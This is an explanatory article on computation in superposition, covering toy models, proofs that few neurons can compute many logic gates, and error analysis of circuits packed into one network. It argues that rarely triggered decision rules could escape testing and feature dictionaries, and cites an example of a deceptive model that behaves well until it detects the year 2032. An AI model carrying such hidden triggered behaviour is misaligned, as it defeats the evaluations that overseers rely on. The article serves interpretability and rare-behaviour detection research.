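# Computation in superposition and rarely used circuits in neural networks

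## Features, circuits and the question about rare ones

Computation in superposition lets a neural network carry out more separate computations than it has neurons, by having many computations share the same neurons. It extends an older idea, superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions to represent them in. Both depend on sparsity, which means that any one input involves only a few of the properties or computations. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out a network's algorithms from its weights and internal activity. It matters in practice because a network that shares its neurons this freely might contain procedures that almost never run and that researchers would miss when inspecting its parts.

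### Neurons, features and circuits

The networks discussed here pass lists of numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. In this literature, the nonlinear function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs on one input form its activation vector, so a layer of 50 neurons gives a point in a 50-dimensional space.

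A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in this space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example "is written in French". The activation vector is then roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

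A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one computation on features, in one layer or across several. It can be as small as a single neuron. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is a logical AND gate, because it outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one direction then picks up a little of the others. This error is called interference. It also arises between circuits that share neurons.

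Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which a single number h stores two features, each absent (0) or present (1). They set h to the first feature minus the second, then read the first back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Features present | h | First feature reads as | Second feature reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
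| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. Suppose that each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. They then occur together on one input in 10,000, so the average squared error, added over the two features, is 0.0002. Storing the first feature perfectly and always reading the second as absent gives an average error of 0.01, fifty times as much. Sharing gives the lower error as long as each feature occurs on fewer than half of all inputs. The ReLU is essential. Shi and colleagues show that the best purely linear reading of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

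### The toy models of 2022

Somebody chose that arrangement by hand. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements unaided. They used synthetic data, so that they knew what the features were. Each input was a list of n feature values, and each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

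h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights whose columns are the directions the network gives to the features, and b is a list of biases. The network uses the same W to compress the features and to rebuild them. Training minimised the squared error of each feature weighted by its importance, a number the experimenters chose to represent how much a real feature would help a real network.

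A network with two dimensions and five features of differing importance represented more of the features as they became sparser. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important in a dimension each, at right angles, and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in the table above, and still left out the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

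Elhage and colleagues explain superposition as a balance between two terms in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Representing one more feature lowers the loss, but each overlap between that feature's direction and another's can raise it. Without the ReLU, adding features that overlap never lowers the loss overall, so the best solution represents exactly as many features as there are dimensions. With the ReLU, some overlaps no longer raise the loss. If one feature is active and its direction points partly away from that of a second, inactive feature, the reading for the second feature is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. A negative bias can remove small positive errors in the same way. Most of the remaining error comes from features that are active together, which is uncommon when features are sparse.

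To separate the effect of importance from that of sparsity, the team returned to two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, varied how often the features were active, and trained ten networks at each setting. The network either left the second feature out, gave it the whole dimension, or made it share the dimension with the first. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt, so the paper compares them to phase changes in physics. In the yes-or-no example above, suppose the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, and each feature occurs with probability p. The average loss is then (1 + I)p² from sharing and Ip from dropping the second feature. Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below I/(1 + I). This threshold is 1/2 when the features are equally important and 1/11 when the second is a tenth as important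 as the first.

The same year, Scherlis and colleagues derived a more exact condition using a related model with a simpler, quadratic loss. In their model, features share dimensions at the optimum only if their values are more heavy-tailed than a normal distribution (kurtosis above 3), and even then only features of middling importance do so. Sparse features tend to satisfy the condition, since they are usually zero and occasionally large.

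Another experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* varied how often one feature occurred. It started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs. When that one feature became more frequent, the others moved away from it. When it became less frequent, it took up less room, and past a certain point the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two pairs of opposite directions. Sparsity across all features therefore encourages them to share dimensions, but a feature much rarer than the others can go unrepresented because errors on it add little to the average loss.

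The paper is cautious about how much of this carries over to large networks, but it points out that features in language must often be very sparse. For example, language models have some information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, and such people presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, the word fragments in which these models process text.

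Researchers can look up the feature directions in a toy model, but they have to estimate them in a real network. A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions, a few of which combine to reconstruct each of a layer's activation vectors. Two common forms are the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations, and the transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input and so can replace the layer.

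### Storing a feature and computing a new one

The 2022 compression model stores a set of values and reproduces them. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post describing work at the research organisation Apollo Research, notes that this toy model shows how to compress sparse variables and read them out again, but leaves open how a network could calculate with them in compressed form. A useful network has to calculate, because each layer produces properties that were not explicit in the layer before, and this requires nonlinear functions of the previous layer's features.

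Computation in superposition here means using shared neurons to compute more separate nonlinear functions of sparse features than there are neurons. For example, a layer that detects whether both features are present in each possible pair of 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons if it used one AND neuron per pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that, for sparse inputs, the number of neurons required grows far more slowly than the number of pairs.

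Training can produce at least a modest version of this. In a second experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and would need 200. Once the features were sparse enough, the trained network computed a usable approximation for more than 40 features.

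The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square of its width, according to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a sequel that corrects the mathematics of the earlier post. Part of the reason is that an absent feature adds nothing to the activation vector, whereas the weights of an idle circuit remain in place and still pick up stray signals from the circuits in use.

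Research on how networks represent features in superposition is also further along than research on how they compute in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) observed that existing work had concentrated on how networks encode features. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) still described representation as fairly well understood and computation as not, and noted that few small models had learned to compute in superposition through training rather than being designed to do so.

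### Rare features and rarely run procedures

Both features and procedures can be rare, and a rare procedure can depend on features that are much more common. An obscure person whom a language model has barely read about is a rare feature. For a rare procedure, suppose a network that handles a company's correspondence represents three features: the message concerns a payment, the message is in a foreign language, and the sender has set a deadline. Each is present in one message out of a hundred. Some of the network's weights could implement a rule that approves the request without further checks when all three features are present, and does nothing otherwise. One neuron could implement this rule by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is zero unless all three features are present. If the features are independent, the rule acts on one message in a million.

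This is a rarely used circuit because it runs on only a tiny fraction of inputs, however common the features it reads. (The network multiplies by all its weights on every input, so "runs" here means "has an effect".) In a million messages, a researcher would find about 10,000 examples of each of the three features and perhaps one case where the rule applies. The circuit's output feature may also be common. If the rule writes to an "approve" direction that dozens of everyday circuits also write to, every feature it touches is common and only its execution is rare. If the network instead gives the combination of the three features its own direction, that combination becomes a rare feature too.

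A rare combination of features need not involve any circuit. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents a red square by activating "red" and "square" together, with no feature for the combination. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. A thousand features allow about 166 million different triples, and the network will have a special response to almost none of them. A rarely used circuit exists only where some weights make the network treat a rare combination differently from the sum of its parts.

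### The argument in three premises

The worry about such circuits takes the form of an argument with three premises.

1. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, by letting circuits that seldom run together share neurons.
2. Ordinary training stores rarely run circuits in this way.
3. Feature dictionaries then fail to expose them.

If all three premises are true, a trained network may contain decision procedures that rarely act and that a list of its features would not reveal. The premises need different kinds of evidence. A proof or a network with hand-set weights can establish the first, which concerns only what is possible. The second is about what training actually does. One reason to expect it, from Hänni and colleagues, is that a network under pressure to learn as many circuits as possible will probably compute them in the most compressed way available. But *Circuits in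 Superposition* notes that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in the way that would reward rarely active circuits. The third premise concerns a method of inspection. One reason to believe it is that researchers fit a dictionary to a sample of activations, and a sample is unlikely to contain inputs that trigger very rare behaviour, as Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* remarks of sparse autoencoders.

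Testing can easily miss the payment rule because its conditions seldom coincide. Nobody planted or disguised the rule, and the network doesn't need to recognise when it is being tested. A trial of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including one on which the rule acts, while ten million messages after release would include about ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies this difference in scale as one reason evaluations miss failures even when the test inputs resemble the real ones.

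New inputs often do not resemble earlier ones. If the company opens a foreign branch and each of the three features rises to one message in ten, the rule acts on one message in a thousand, up from one in a million. The increase could be larger still if the features start to occur together. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study outputs too improbable for random sampling to find because a shift in the inputs can make them much more likely. In an illustration from the Alignment Research Center, an action is catastrophic only if 20 features coincide, each active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of this is 10⁻⁴⁰.

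Methods for finding rare behaviour without examining a model's internals have improved. *PosteriorBench* (2026) poses the task of sampling probable transcripts that show a given behaviour without waiting for them to occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that elicited severe resource consumption in twelve language models and estimated its probability under a reference distribution of prompts. Both, however, require someone to specify the behaviour first. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that methods that examine internals hold more promise for this problem. Hilton's example is a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, but the argument applies equally to a rule that nobody intended.

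Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that if researchers could list every feature in a network, they could begin to make claims of the form "no circuit of this type exists", which would cover even inputs unlike any that had been tried. Explaining individual outputs is not enough to support such claims. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish explaining why a model did what it did on one example from analyzing its circuits in general. They see interference weights as a central obstacle to the general analysis. These weights are connections between features that exist only because the features share dimensions, and they do no useful work. If a rule never ran during testing, there is no example of it to explain, so anyone looking for it has to distinguish its weights from the interference weights.

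## Proofs that few neurons can compute many logic gates

The clearest support for the first premise, that a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, comes from constructions. In these, researchers choose the weights themselves and prove that the network works. Most of these constructions address the same task. The input is a list of m features, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), with at most s on at once. A single layer of neurons must compute the AND of every pair of features, meaning that for each pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs gives the answer. Hänni and colleagues call this the universal AND circuit.

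The simple solution uses one AND neuron for each of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features. It works perfectly but leaves nearly all the neurons idle. If three features are on, they form three pairs, so three neurons are active and the other 499,497 output zero.

The weighted sums that produce the final answers do not count towards the size of the network. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks on this task, treats them as representing later layers that might use many of the pairs. The number of neurons is what is limited, because AND is not linear and the neurons do the nonlinear computation. Without any neurons, the best approximation to AND is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 on every input.

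### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni and colleagues randomly connect each neuron to each feature with a small probability p, and every connection has weight 1. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs one less than the number of its connected features that are on, or zero if none are. Its output is therefore nonzero only when at least two of those features are on. To read off the AND of a pair of features, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

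Suppose there are 10,000 neurons for the 1,000 features, and p = 0.05. Each neuron then reads about 50 features, which form about 1,250 pairs. For any given pair, about 25 neurons (10,000 × 0.05²) read both members. If both are on and all other features are off, all 25 neurons output exactly 1, so their average is also 1. If only one feature is on, all 25 output 0.

Other active features cause errors. Of the 25 neurons that read a given pair, about 1.25 also read any given third feature. If the pair and the third feature are all on, those neurons output 2 instead of 1, which raises the average by 1.25/25, or 0.05. The average rises by the same amount when only one member of the pair is on together with an unrelated feature. If neither member is on, a neuron responds only if it reads at least two unrelated active features.

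| Members of the pair that are on | Other features on | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 1 | 1 |
| Both | One | 1 | 1.05 |
| One | None | 0 | 0 |
| One | One | 0 | 0.05 |
| Neither | Two | 0 | 0.0025 |

This network has a fiftieth as many neurons as the plain solution, but it relies on few features being on at once. When ten are on, the nine unrelated features raise the average reading for a pair with one active member to 0.45, when it should be 0. When twenty are on, the average reading is 0.95.

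A smaller connection probability p reduces interference, because each unrelated feature adds an average error of p, but it also leaves fewer neurons for each pair of features. At p = 0.01, the average pair would share only one neuron, and more than a third of pairs would share none.

The method also works for larger combinations. With a bias of −2, a neuron responds only when at least three of its features are on. If p rises to about 0.136, each of the 166 million possible triples has about 25 neurons connected to all three features, though each unrelated feature now adds an error of about 0.136. The payment rule described earlier depends on the AND of one such triple. The wiring doesn't depend on how often a combination occurs, so a triple that occurs once in a million inputs has as many neurons, on average, as a common one.

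### Average error and worst-case error

Because the wiring is random, some pairs share far fewer neurons than average. In the example with 1,000 features, about three of the 499,500 pairs would share six neurons or fewer. If a pair shares only six, and an unrelated feature connects to three of them, that feature alone causes an error of 0.5.

There are about 500 million ways to choose a pair of features and a third feature. In roughly 60 of them, the third feature causes an error of at least one half, so the network would compute the pair's AND as true whenever the third feature and only one member of the pair are on. Random testing would be unlikely to find these combinations, and because the weights are fixed, each one would produce the same mistake every time.

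Hänni and colleagues prove a theorem that rules out such cases. For a fixed s, it guarantees an error below a chosen ε for every pair, on every input with at most s features on. They set p to (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons, so that each pair shares about (log m)⁴ neurons on average. When m is large, every pair shares close to this number, so none has far too few. Keeping the interference below ε then takes on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons.

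The proof shows that a random wiring fails on any one input with a probability that shrinks faster than every power of m. There are at most about mˢ possible inputs, so when m is large enough, some wiring works on all of them, including any that an adversary picks. The proof does not identify a particular wiring that does this.

The required width is polylogarithmic: it grows as a power of the logarithm of m, while the number of pairs grows as m². But an eighth power of a logarithm is enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, with logarithms to base 2, it is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, and requiring ε = 0.1 multiplies it by 100, which eliminates the saving. For a thousand features, the same factor is about 100 million, some 200 times the number of pairs. Natural logarithms would give smaller figures, and the theorem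 leaves the constant in front unspecified, so these numbers don't estimate how many neurons a network needs. The theorem establishes how the required width grows, but the worked example is better evidence that sharing neurons can reduce the number needed at ordinary sizes, provided occasional errors are acceptable.

Shared neurons also make errors occur in bursts. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a single layer of threshold units that computes logic gates from randomly chosen feature directions and random sparse inputs. They derived the exact number of dimensions at which the layer becomes reliable, under two definitions of reliability. Driving the expected number of wrong outputs to zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability. For example, a layer that gets every output right in 999 cases out of 1,000, but gets 5,000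 outputs wrong in the remaining case, still averages five errors per case. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in dimensions to such rare, simultaneous failures among outputs that share inputs.

### Readings accurate enough to reuse

A later layer can build on these answers only if they are accurate enough. Hänni and colleagues make this precise with a definition. A layer represents a set of features ε-linearly if, for each feature k, there is a list of weights r_k whose weighted sum of the activations a(x) stays within ε of the feature's true value f_k(x):

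|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every input x

The condition applies equally to common and rare inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* used a weaker standard, the average squared error after a ReLU, which barely changes if the network fails on one input in a million.

Interpretability researchers often use another standard, linear separability. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activations is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. The definition sets no minimum gap, so a feature would qualify even if the sum were 0.5001 when it is present and 0.4999 when it is absent.

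Separability is too weak to compute with, because the AND of two separable features may not be separable, even after another layer of ReLU neurons. Suppose the activations are a point (x₁, x₂) in a square centred on zero. The first feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the second when x₂ ≥ 0, so both are separable. Their AND is false at P = (0, 0.5) and true at Q = (0.5, 0). To separate the AND, a weighted sum of the layer's outputs would have to be higher at Q than at P. It would also have to be higher immediately to the right of P, where the AND is true, than immediately below Q, where it is false. But the sum is continuous, so it would then have to be at least as high at P as at Q, which is a contradiction.

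Hänni and colleagues state this result as a theorem, but the example in their proof sketch defines the second feature as x₂ > 0, which leaves the AND separable. Four ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both features are present. Their argument does show that no layer can give the AND a fixed margin, because inputs where the AND is true lie arbitrarily close to inputs where it is false, and any given layer can magnify a difference only by a limited factor.

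Features with an ε-linear representation can serve as inputs to further gates. If the readings of two features are each within ε of the truth, ReLU(first reading + second reading − 1) is within 2ε of their AND. The error can therefore double at each layer. An error of 0.01 could grow to 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to tell 0 from 1 from the reading.

Other logical functions can be built from AND. Once a layer makes x₁ AND x₂ readable alongside the original features, x₁ OR x₂ can be computed as x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂). XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two is on, is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Any logical function of a few features is a weighted sum of ANDs of various sizes, so in principle one wide layer can compute it. But the width needed to compute a deep circuit in one layer grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

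### Inputs in superposition and deep circuits

In the example above, the layer received each feature as a separate number. A layer in the middle of a network is more likely to receive features in superposition. If their directions are nearly perpendicular, a weighted sum recovers each feature with a small error, and the random wiring can then connect the recovered features to neurons as before. Both steps are linear, so a single set of weights can perform them.

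Each neuron now adds up small errors from all the features it reads, including those that are off, so more neurons are needed. According to the theorem, computing the AND of every pair takes about √m/ε² neurons, ignoring powers of log m. For a million features, √m is 1,000. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for this task, but in the theorems that exponent applies to deep circuits.

A deep circuit here is a sequence of layers with m gates each, where every gate takes one or two outputs of the previous layer as input. The network computes only those m gates at each step, because computing a gate for every pair of outputs would roughly square the number of features at each layer. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute gates with error-correction layers, which remove interference before it builds up.

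An error-correction layer adds each feature's value, including any error, to a random set of about √(d/s) of the layer's d neurons, with random signs. Each neuron sums its inputs, and a staircase-shaped function rounds the total to the nearest whole number. One step of the staircase is 3 × ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2/3), which is 0 for x up to 1/3 and 1 for x from 2/3 upwards. A total of 1.2 becomes exactly 1, so small errors disappear.

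Rounding can fail in two ways. First, if three or more active features write to the same neuron, their total can exceed 2, where the staircase ends, and some of the signal is lost. Sparsity makes such collisions uncommon. Second, accumulated interference can move a total more than 1/3 away from the correct whole number. This second failure determines the width. When few features are on, each neuron adds up readings of about m/√d features. If each reading has an error of about 1/√d with random sign, the errors add up to about √m/d^(3/4), which is small only when d exceeds roughly m^(2/3).

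The resulting theorem is that a network with about m^(2/3)s² neurons per layer, again ignoring powers of log m, can reproduce any such circuit in twice as many layers. The circuit's depth can be as large as any fixed power of m, but at most s features can be on at each layer. For a million gates per layer, m^(2/3) is 10,000, which must still be multiplied by s² and the logarithmic factors.

For a fixed s and large m, the theorem covers every input with s features on, including any that would run a rarely used circuit. It allows failure on a negligible fraction of inputs, but "negligible" means smaller than any power of 1/m, and there are at most about mˢ such inputs, so the allowed fraction amounts to less than one input. The proof itself warrants more caution, because Shi and colleagues describe it as a sketch with draft supporting material.

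### Random networks already contain the answers

Hänni and colleagues prove that very little of this wiring needs to be specially arranged, which bears on whether training could find it. They consider a layer with no biases, whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and whose inputs are the separate features. With high probability, this layer represents the AND of every pair of features ε-linearly once it has about 1/ε² neurons, up to powers of log m.

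Only the readout depends on the pair. It gives a neuron a positive weight if the neuron's own weights on the two features have the same sign, and a negative weight of the same size if they have opposite signs. Suppose the random weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are on. If only one member of the pair is on, both groups of neurons output about 0.40 on average, so they cancel in the readout. If both are on, the same-sign neurons output about 0.80 on average and the opposite-sign neurons about 0.33. The same-sign average is higher because weights of the same sign reinforce each other, and the ReLU keeps the large positive totals while discarding the negative ones. The readout scales this difference to 1.

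A corollary covers inputs in superposition with exactly s active features. In this case, the number of features can be any fixed power of the number of neurons, with an error of about 1/√d.

This result weakens the evidence that probes provide. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's activations to detect some property. If random weights make every pairwise AND readable, a successful probe does not show that training put the property there or that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's 2024 observation that probes can find the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models. They give the same warning about feature dictionaries, since a direction that explains much of the variation in a layer may still have no effect on what the network does next.

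The combination of the payment rule's three conditions may therefore be readable even in a network that doesn't have the rule, so evidence for the rule has to include the later weights that act on the combination, or the effects of those weights. A failed probe is also weak evidence against the rule. The theorem's readout is constructed from the network's known weights and, as Shi and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a finite set of examples will work. Such a probe would have very few positive examples of a combination that occurs once in a million inputs.

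### The cost of computing chosen outputs

Computing every pair is a special case, because the network needs no information about which pairs to compute. A trained network presumably needs to compute particular combinations and send each result to a particular place. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit work out how large a network this requires. The network must compute m′ chosen ANDs and output them in a chosen order. The same architecture must handle every possible choice, with only its parameters changing.

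A counting argument gives the minimum number of bits needed to specify the parameters. The ANDs of any m′ pairs can be arranged in m′! different orders, and each order is a different function. A network with fixed parameters computes only one function, so the architecture needs at least m′! different parameter settings. Distinguishing that many settings takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′.

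For a million outputs, the total is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million parameters at eight bits each. A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons has n² weights, so a network with one such layer would need about 1,520 neurons. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of neurons must be at least of order √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n chosen outputs. The argument does not depend on the activation function or on how the neurons connect.

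Storing features takes far fewer dimensions than computing with them. If only a few features are on at once, on the order of log m′ dimensions are enough to represent m′ features. For a million features, log₂ m′ is about 20.

The counting argument also implies that a network computing a million gates needs about 18.5 bits per gate, or between two and three eight-bit parameters, however often each gate runs. A network that has to include many unrelated rules therefore needs parameters for the rare ones too.

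Whether a network has to include rarely used circuits depends on how one measures its accuracy. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make mistakes on up to a fixed fraction of inputs, below one half. The same parameters could then represent two functions that rarely differ, so the proof counts only functions that differ on enough inputs to remain distinguishable despite the errors. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. The bound is still of order m′ log m′ bits, but only because the test uses m′ chosen inputs, each of which turns on the two members of one chosen pair.

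The bound could fail on a broader set of inputs. Suppose the task is to compute 1,000 chosen pairs out of the 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 features, and the test uses every input with exactly two features on. A network that always outputs zeros would be completely right on 99.8% of these inputs, and it would need no parameters to specify the task. The lower bound therefore applies to networks that compute their gates correctly when those gates should be active. A network that only has to do well on average could use fewer parameters by leaving out rare gates.

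### Why the bound does not apply to a single function

The universal AND construction is consistent with this limit, even though its width grows only as a power of log m, while the bound for all the pairs, with m′ equal to m(m − 1)/2, grows slightly faster than m. Shi and colleagues point out that the two results concern different tasks. The counting argument shows that nearly all the functions in a large family need long descriptions, but it does not bound the cost of any single function, and computing all pairs is one fixed function. Similarly, most long strings of digits have no short description, but some do, such as a million zeros.

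This is easier to see when the order of the outputs does not matter, because a task is then a set of m′ pairs. Specifying 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs still takes at least about 9,000 bits. But there is only one way to choose all 499,500, so the counting bound for the complete set is zero. In the universal AND network, the readout weights store which answer goes to which output, and the neuron count does not include those weights.

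A trained network could likewise use fewer bits than the bound suggests to compute an orderly collection of gates. For example, a short description is enough to specify the AND of each feature with the next one in a list. The bound limits how many arbitrary, unrelated rules a network can hold. If the outputs are unordered and errors are allowed, the bound falls to order m′ bits and holds only when the task includes at most half of all possible pairs.

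### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any m′ chosen ANDs exactly, using on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers. The neuron count is only √(log m′) times their lower bound.

The network represents each feature by a small random set of neurons, about log m′ of them, so most pairs of features share no neurons. Each gate also has a random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel, and both of the gate's inputs feed into it. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the channel respond when both inputs are on. The network then averages over each channel, writes the results to new small sets of neurons, and rounds them to 0 or 1. Written out in full, these steps expand the compressed features into long lists and compress them again. Both operations are linear, so their weights multiply into a single n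 × n matrix, and the running network never contains the long lists.

The universal AND construction instead uses input channels, where each feature has a random set of neurons that does not depend on the gates it feeds, and the gate for a pair of features relies on the neurons their sets share. Output channels work well for a feature in few gates, but a feature in thousands of gates would feed into thousands of channels and disturb too many neurons. Adler and Shavit therefore use output channels for features in at most m′^(1/4) gates, which is about 32 when m′ is a million, and input channels for pairs of features that are both in more gates than that. Gates that combine a feature from each group need a mixture of the two methods and an additional neuron. This neuron detects when two features that are each in an extremely large number of gates are on together, and shuts down the part of the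 network that would otherwise give false answers.

The rounding removes errors completely, so any number of these networks can be chained without errors building up. A layer of n neurons can compute nearly n² gates this way, compared with about n^(3/2) in the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues. Thresholding after each stage, which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) credits for the near-quadratic figure, cannot be the whole explanation, since the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues also round their values. Shi and colleagues add that any linear reading with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after thresholding. Part of the difference probably comes from how many neurons each feature is written to. Error-correction layers write a feature to about √n neurons when few features are on, so each neuron picks up slight interference from many features, whereas sets of about log m′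 neurons seldom overlap.

This efficiency requires that few features be active at once. The basic form of Adler and Shavit's network allows only two. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v × 2ᵛ × log m, and for ten active features v × 2ᵛ is already 10,240. A better construction might need fewer neurons, but some form of sparsity seems unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report that a single layer able to compute chosen ANDs on arbitrary inputs, with substantially fewer neurons than gates, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a large collection of 0–1 vectors much faster than by checking every pair.

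## Packing whole circuits into one network: error analysis and hand-set weights

The networks in these proofs compute logic gates on features that are either on or off. A decision procedure could have several layers and use values that vary continuously. In *Circuits in Superposition* (October 2024), Bushnaq and Mendel extended the approach from gates to arbitrary small networks. They asked how many small networks, each doing an unrelated task, one large network can hold if only a few are active on any one input. In *Circuits in Superposition 2* (June 2025), Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected the mathematics. Six months later, they tested the corrected version with hand-set weights.

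### Placing small networks inside a large one

Suppose there are T circuits, each a network with L layers of d neurons. The large network also has L layers, with D neurons in each. Td is larger than D, so the circuits can't all have neurons of their own. At most z circuits run on any one input. The rest receive zeros, and their neurons should output zeros.

In the hand-set test, 557 circuits (T) of four neurons each (d) had to fit into 1,000 real neurons (D), for a total of 2,228 circuit neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq divide the real neurons into four groups of 250, one for each neuron of a circuit, so that neurons in the same circuit, which are often active together, never share a real neuron. Within a group, each circuit gets S real neurons that all hold the same value, and the next layer uses their average. The test used S = 6, so each real neuron served about 13 circuits (557 × 6/250).

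Linsefors and Bushnaq space the copies at regular intervals, which they choose using prime numbers so that no two circuits share more than one neuron within a group. One running circuit can therefore disturb at most one of another circuit's six copies, which changes the average by at most a sixth of the running circuit's value.

A weight w from one neuron to another in a circuit contributes w/6 to the large network's weight from each copy of the first neuron to each copy of the second. Each weight in the large network is the sum of these contributions from all 557 circuits. The arrangement changes at random from layer to layer. Otherwise, two circuits that interfered in one layer would interfere again in the next, and the errors would be much larger. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this only when they wrote the code.

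Each circuit must meet two conditions. When idle, it must be robust to noise, meaning that a small disturbance at its input leaves its output at exactly zero. Adding two neurons that act as a switch can give this property to a circuit that lacks it. When running, the circuit must not amplify small errors relative to its signal.

### How errors arise and spread

An idle circuit picks up part of a running circuit's value if the two share a neuron. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this the embedding overlap error. The chance of an overlap is about S²d/D, or 14% in the test, and the resulting error is 1/S of the running circuit's value. The average squared error from one running circuit is d/D, because S cancels, and z running circuits give zd/D. With one circuit running in the test, most idle circuits have an error of exactly 0 and about one in seven has an error of 1/6. The root-mean-square error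 is about 0.06, for a signal of 1.

Noise can also push a neuron's input across zero, so that the neuron is on when it should be off, or the reverse. This ReLU activation error does not matter, because it is never larger than the noise that causes it. For example, if noise of 0.15 raises a neuron's input from −0.1 to 0.05, the neuron outputs 0.05 instead of 0.

The largest error, called the propagation error, comes from circuits that are off, because their weights stay in place. In the next layer, these weights multiply any noise the circuits have picked up and add the result to neurons that running circuits also use. All T circuits therefore produce noise, even though only z of them produce a signal.

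In the test, each neuron receives noise from about 13 circuits. Averaging over six copies divides the squared noise by six, which leaves about 2.2 times the squared noise of a single circuit. In general, this factor is Td/D, which is above 1 whenever circuits share neurons. If the squared noise were multiplied by this factor at every layer, it would grow exponentially with depth. With 62,500 circuits instead of 557, the factor would be 250, and the noise would overwhelm the signal within a few layers.

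The ReLU prevents this as long as the noise is still small. A neuron that serves only idle circuits has an input below zero, so it outputs exactly zero. Noise can therefore travel from running circuits to idle ones and back, but it hardly spreads among the idle circuits. In each layer after the first, a running circuit gains a squared error of about zd/D × Td/D, or zTd²/D². These squared errors add up across layers instead of multiplying.

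| Layer | Error in an idle circuit | Error in a running circuit | Running circuit in the test, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(zd/D) | √((z − 1)d/D) | 0 |
| 2 | √(zd/D) | √(zTd²/D²) | 0.09 |
| 5 | √(zd/D) | √(4zTd²/D²) | 0.19 |

The last column isolates the effect of the idle circuits. With only one circuit running, no other signal interferes with it, and its first layer has no error. From the second layer on, its own signal comes back as noise through the idle circuits that share its neurons.

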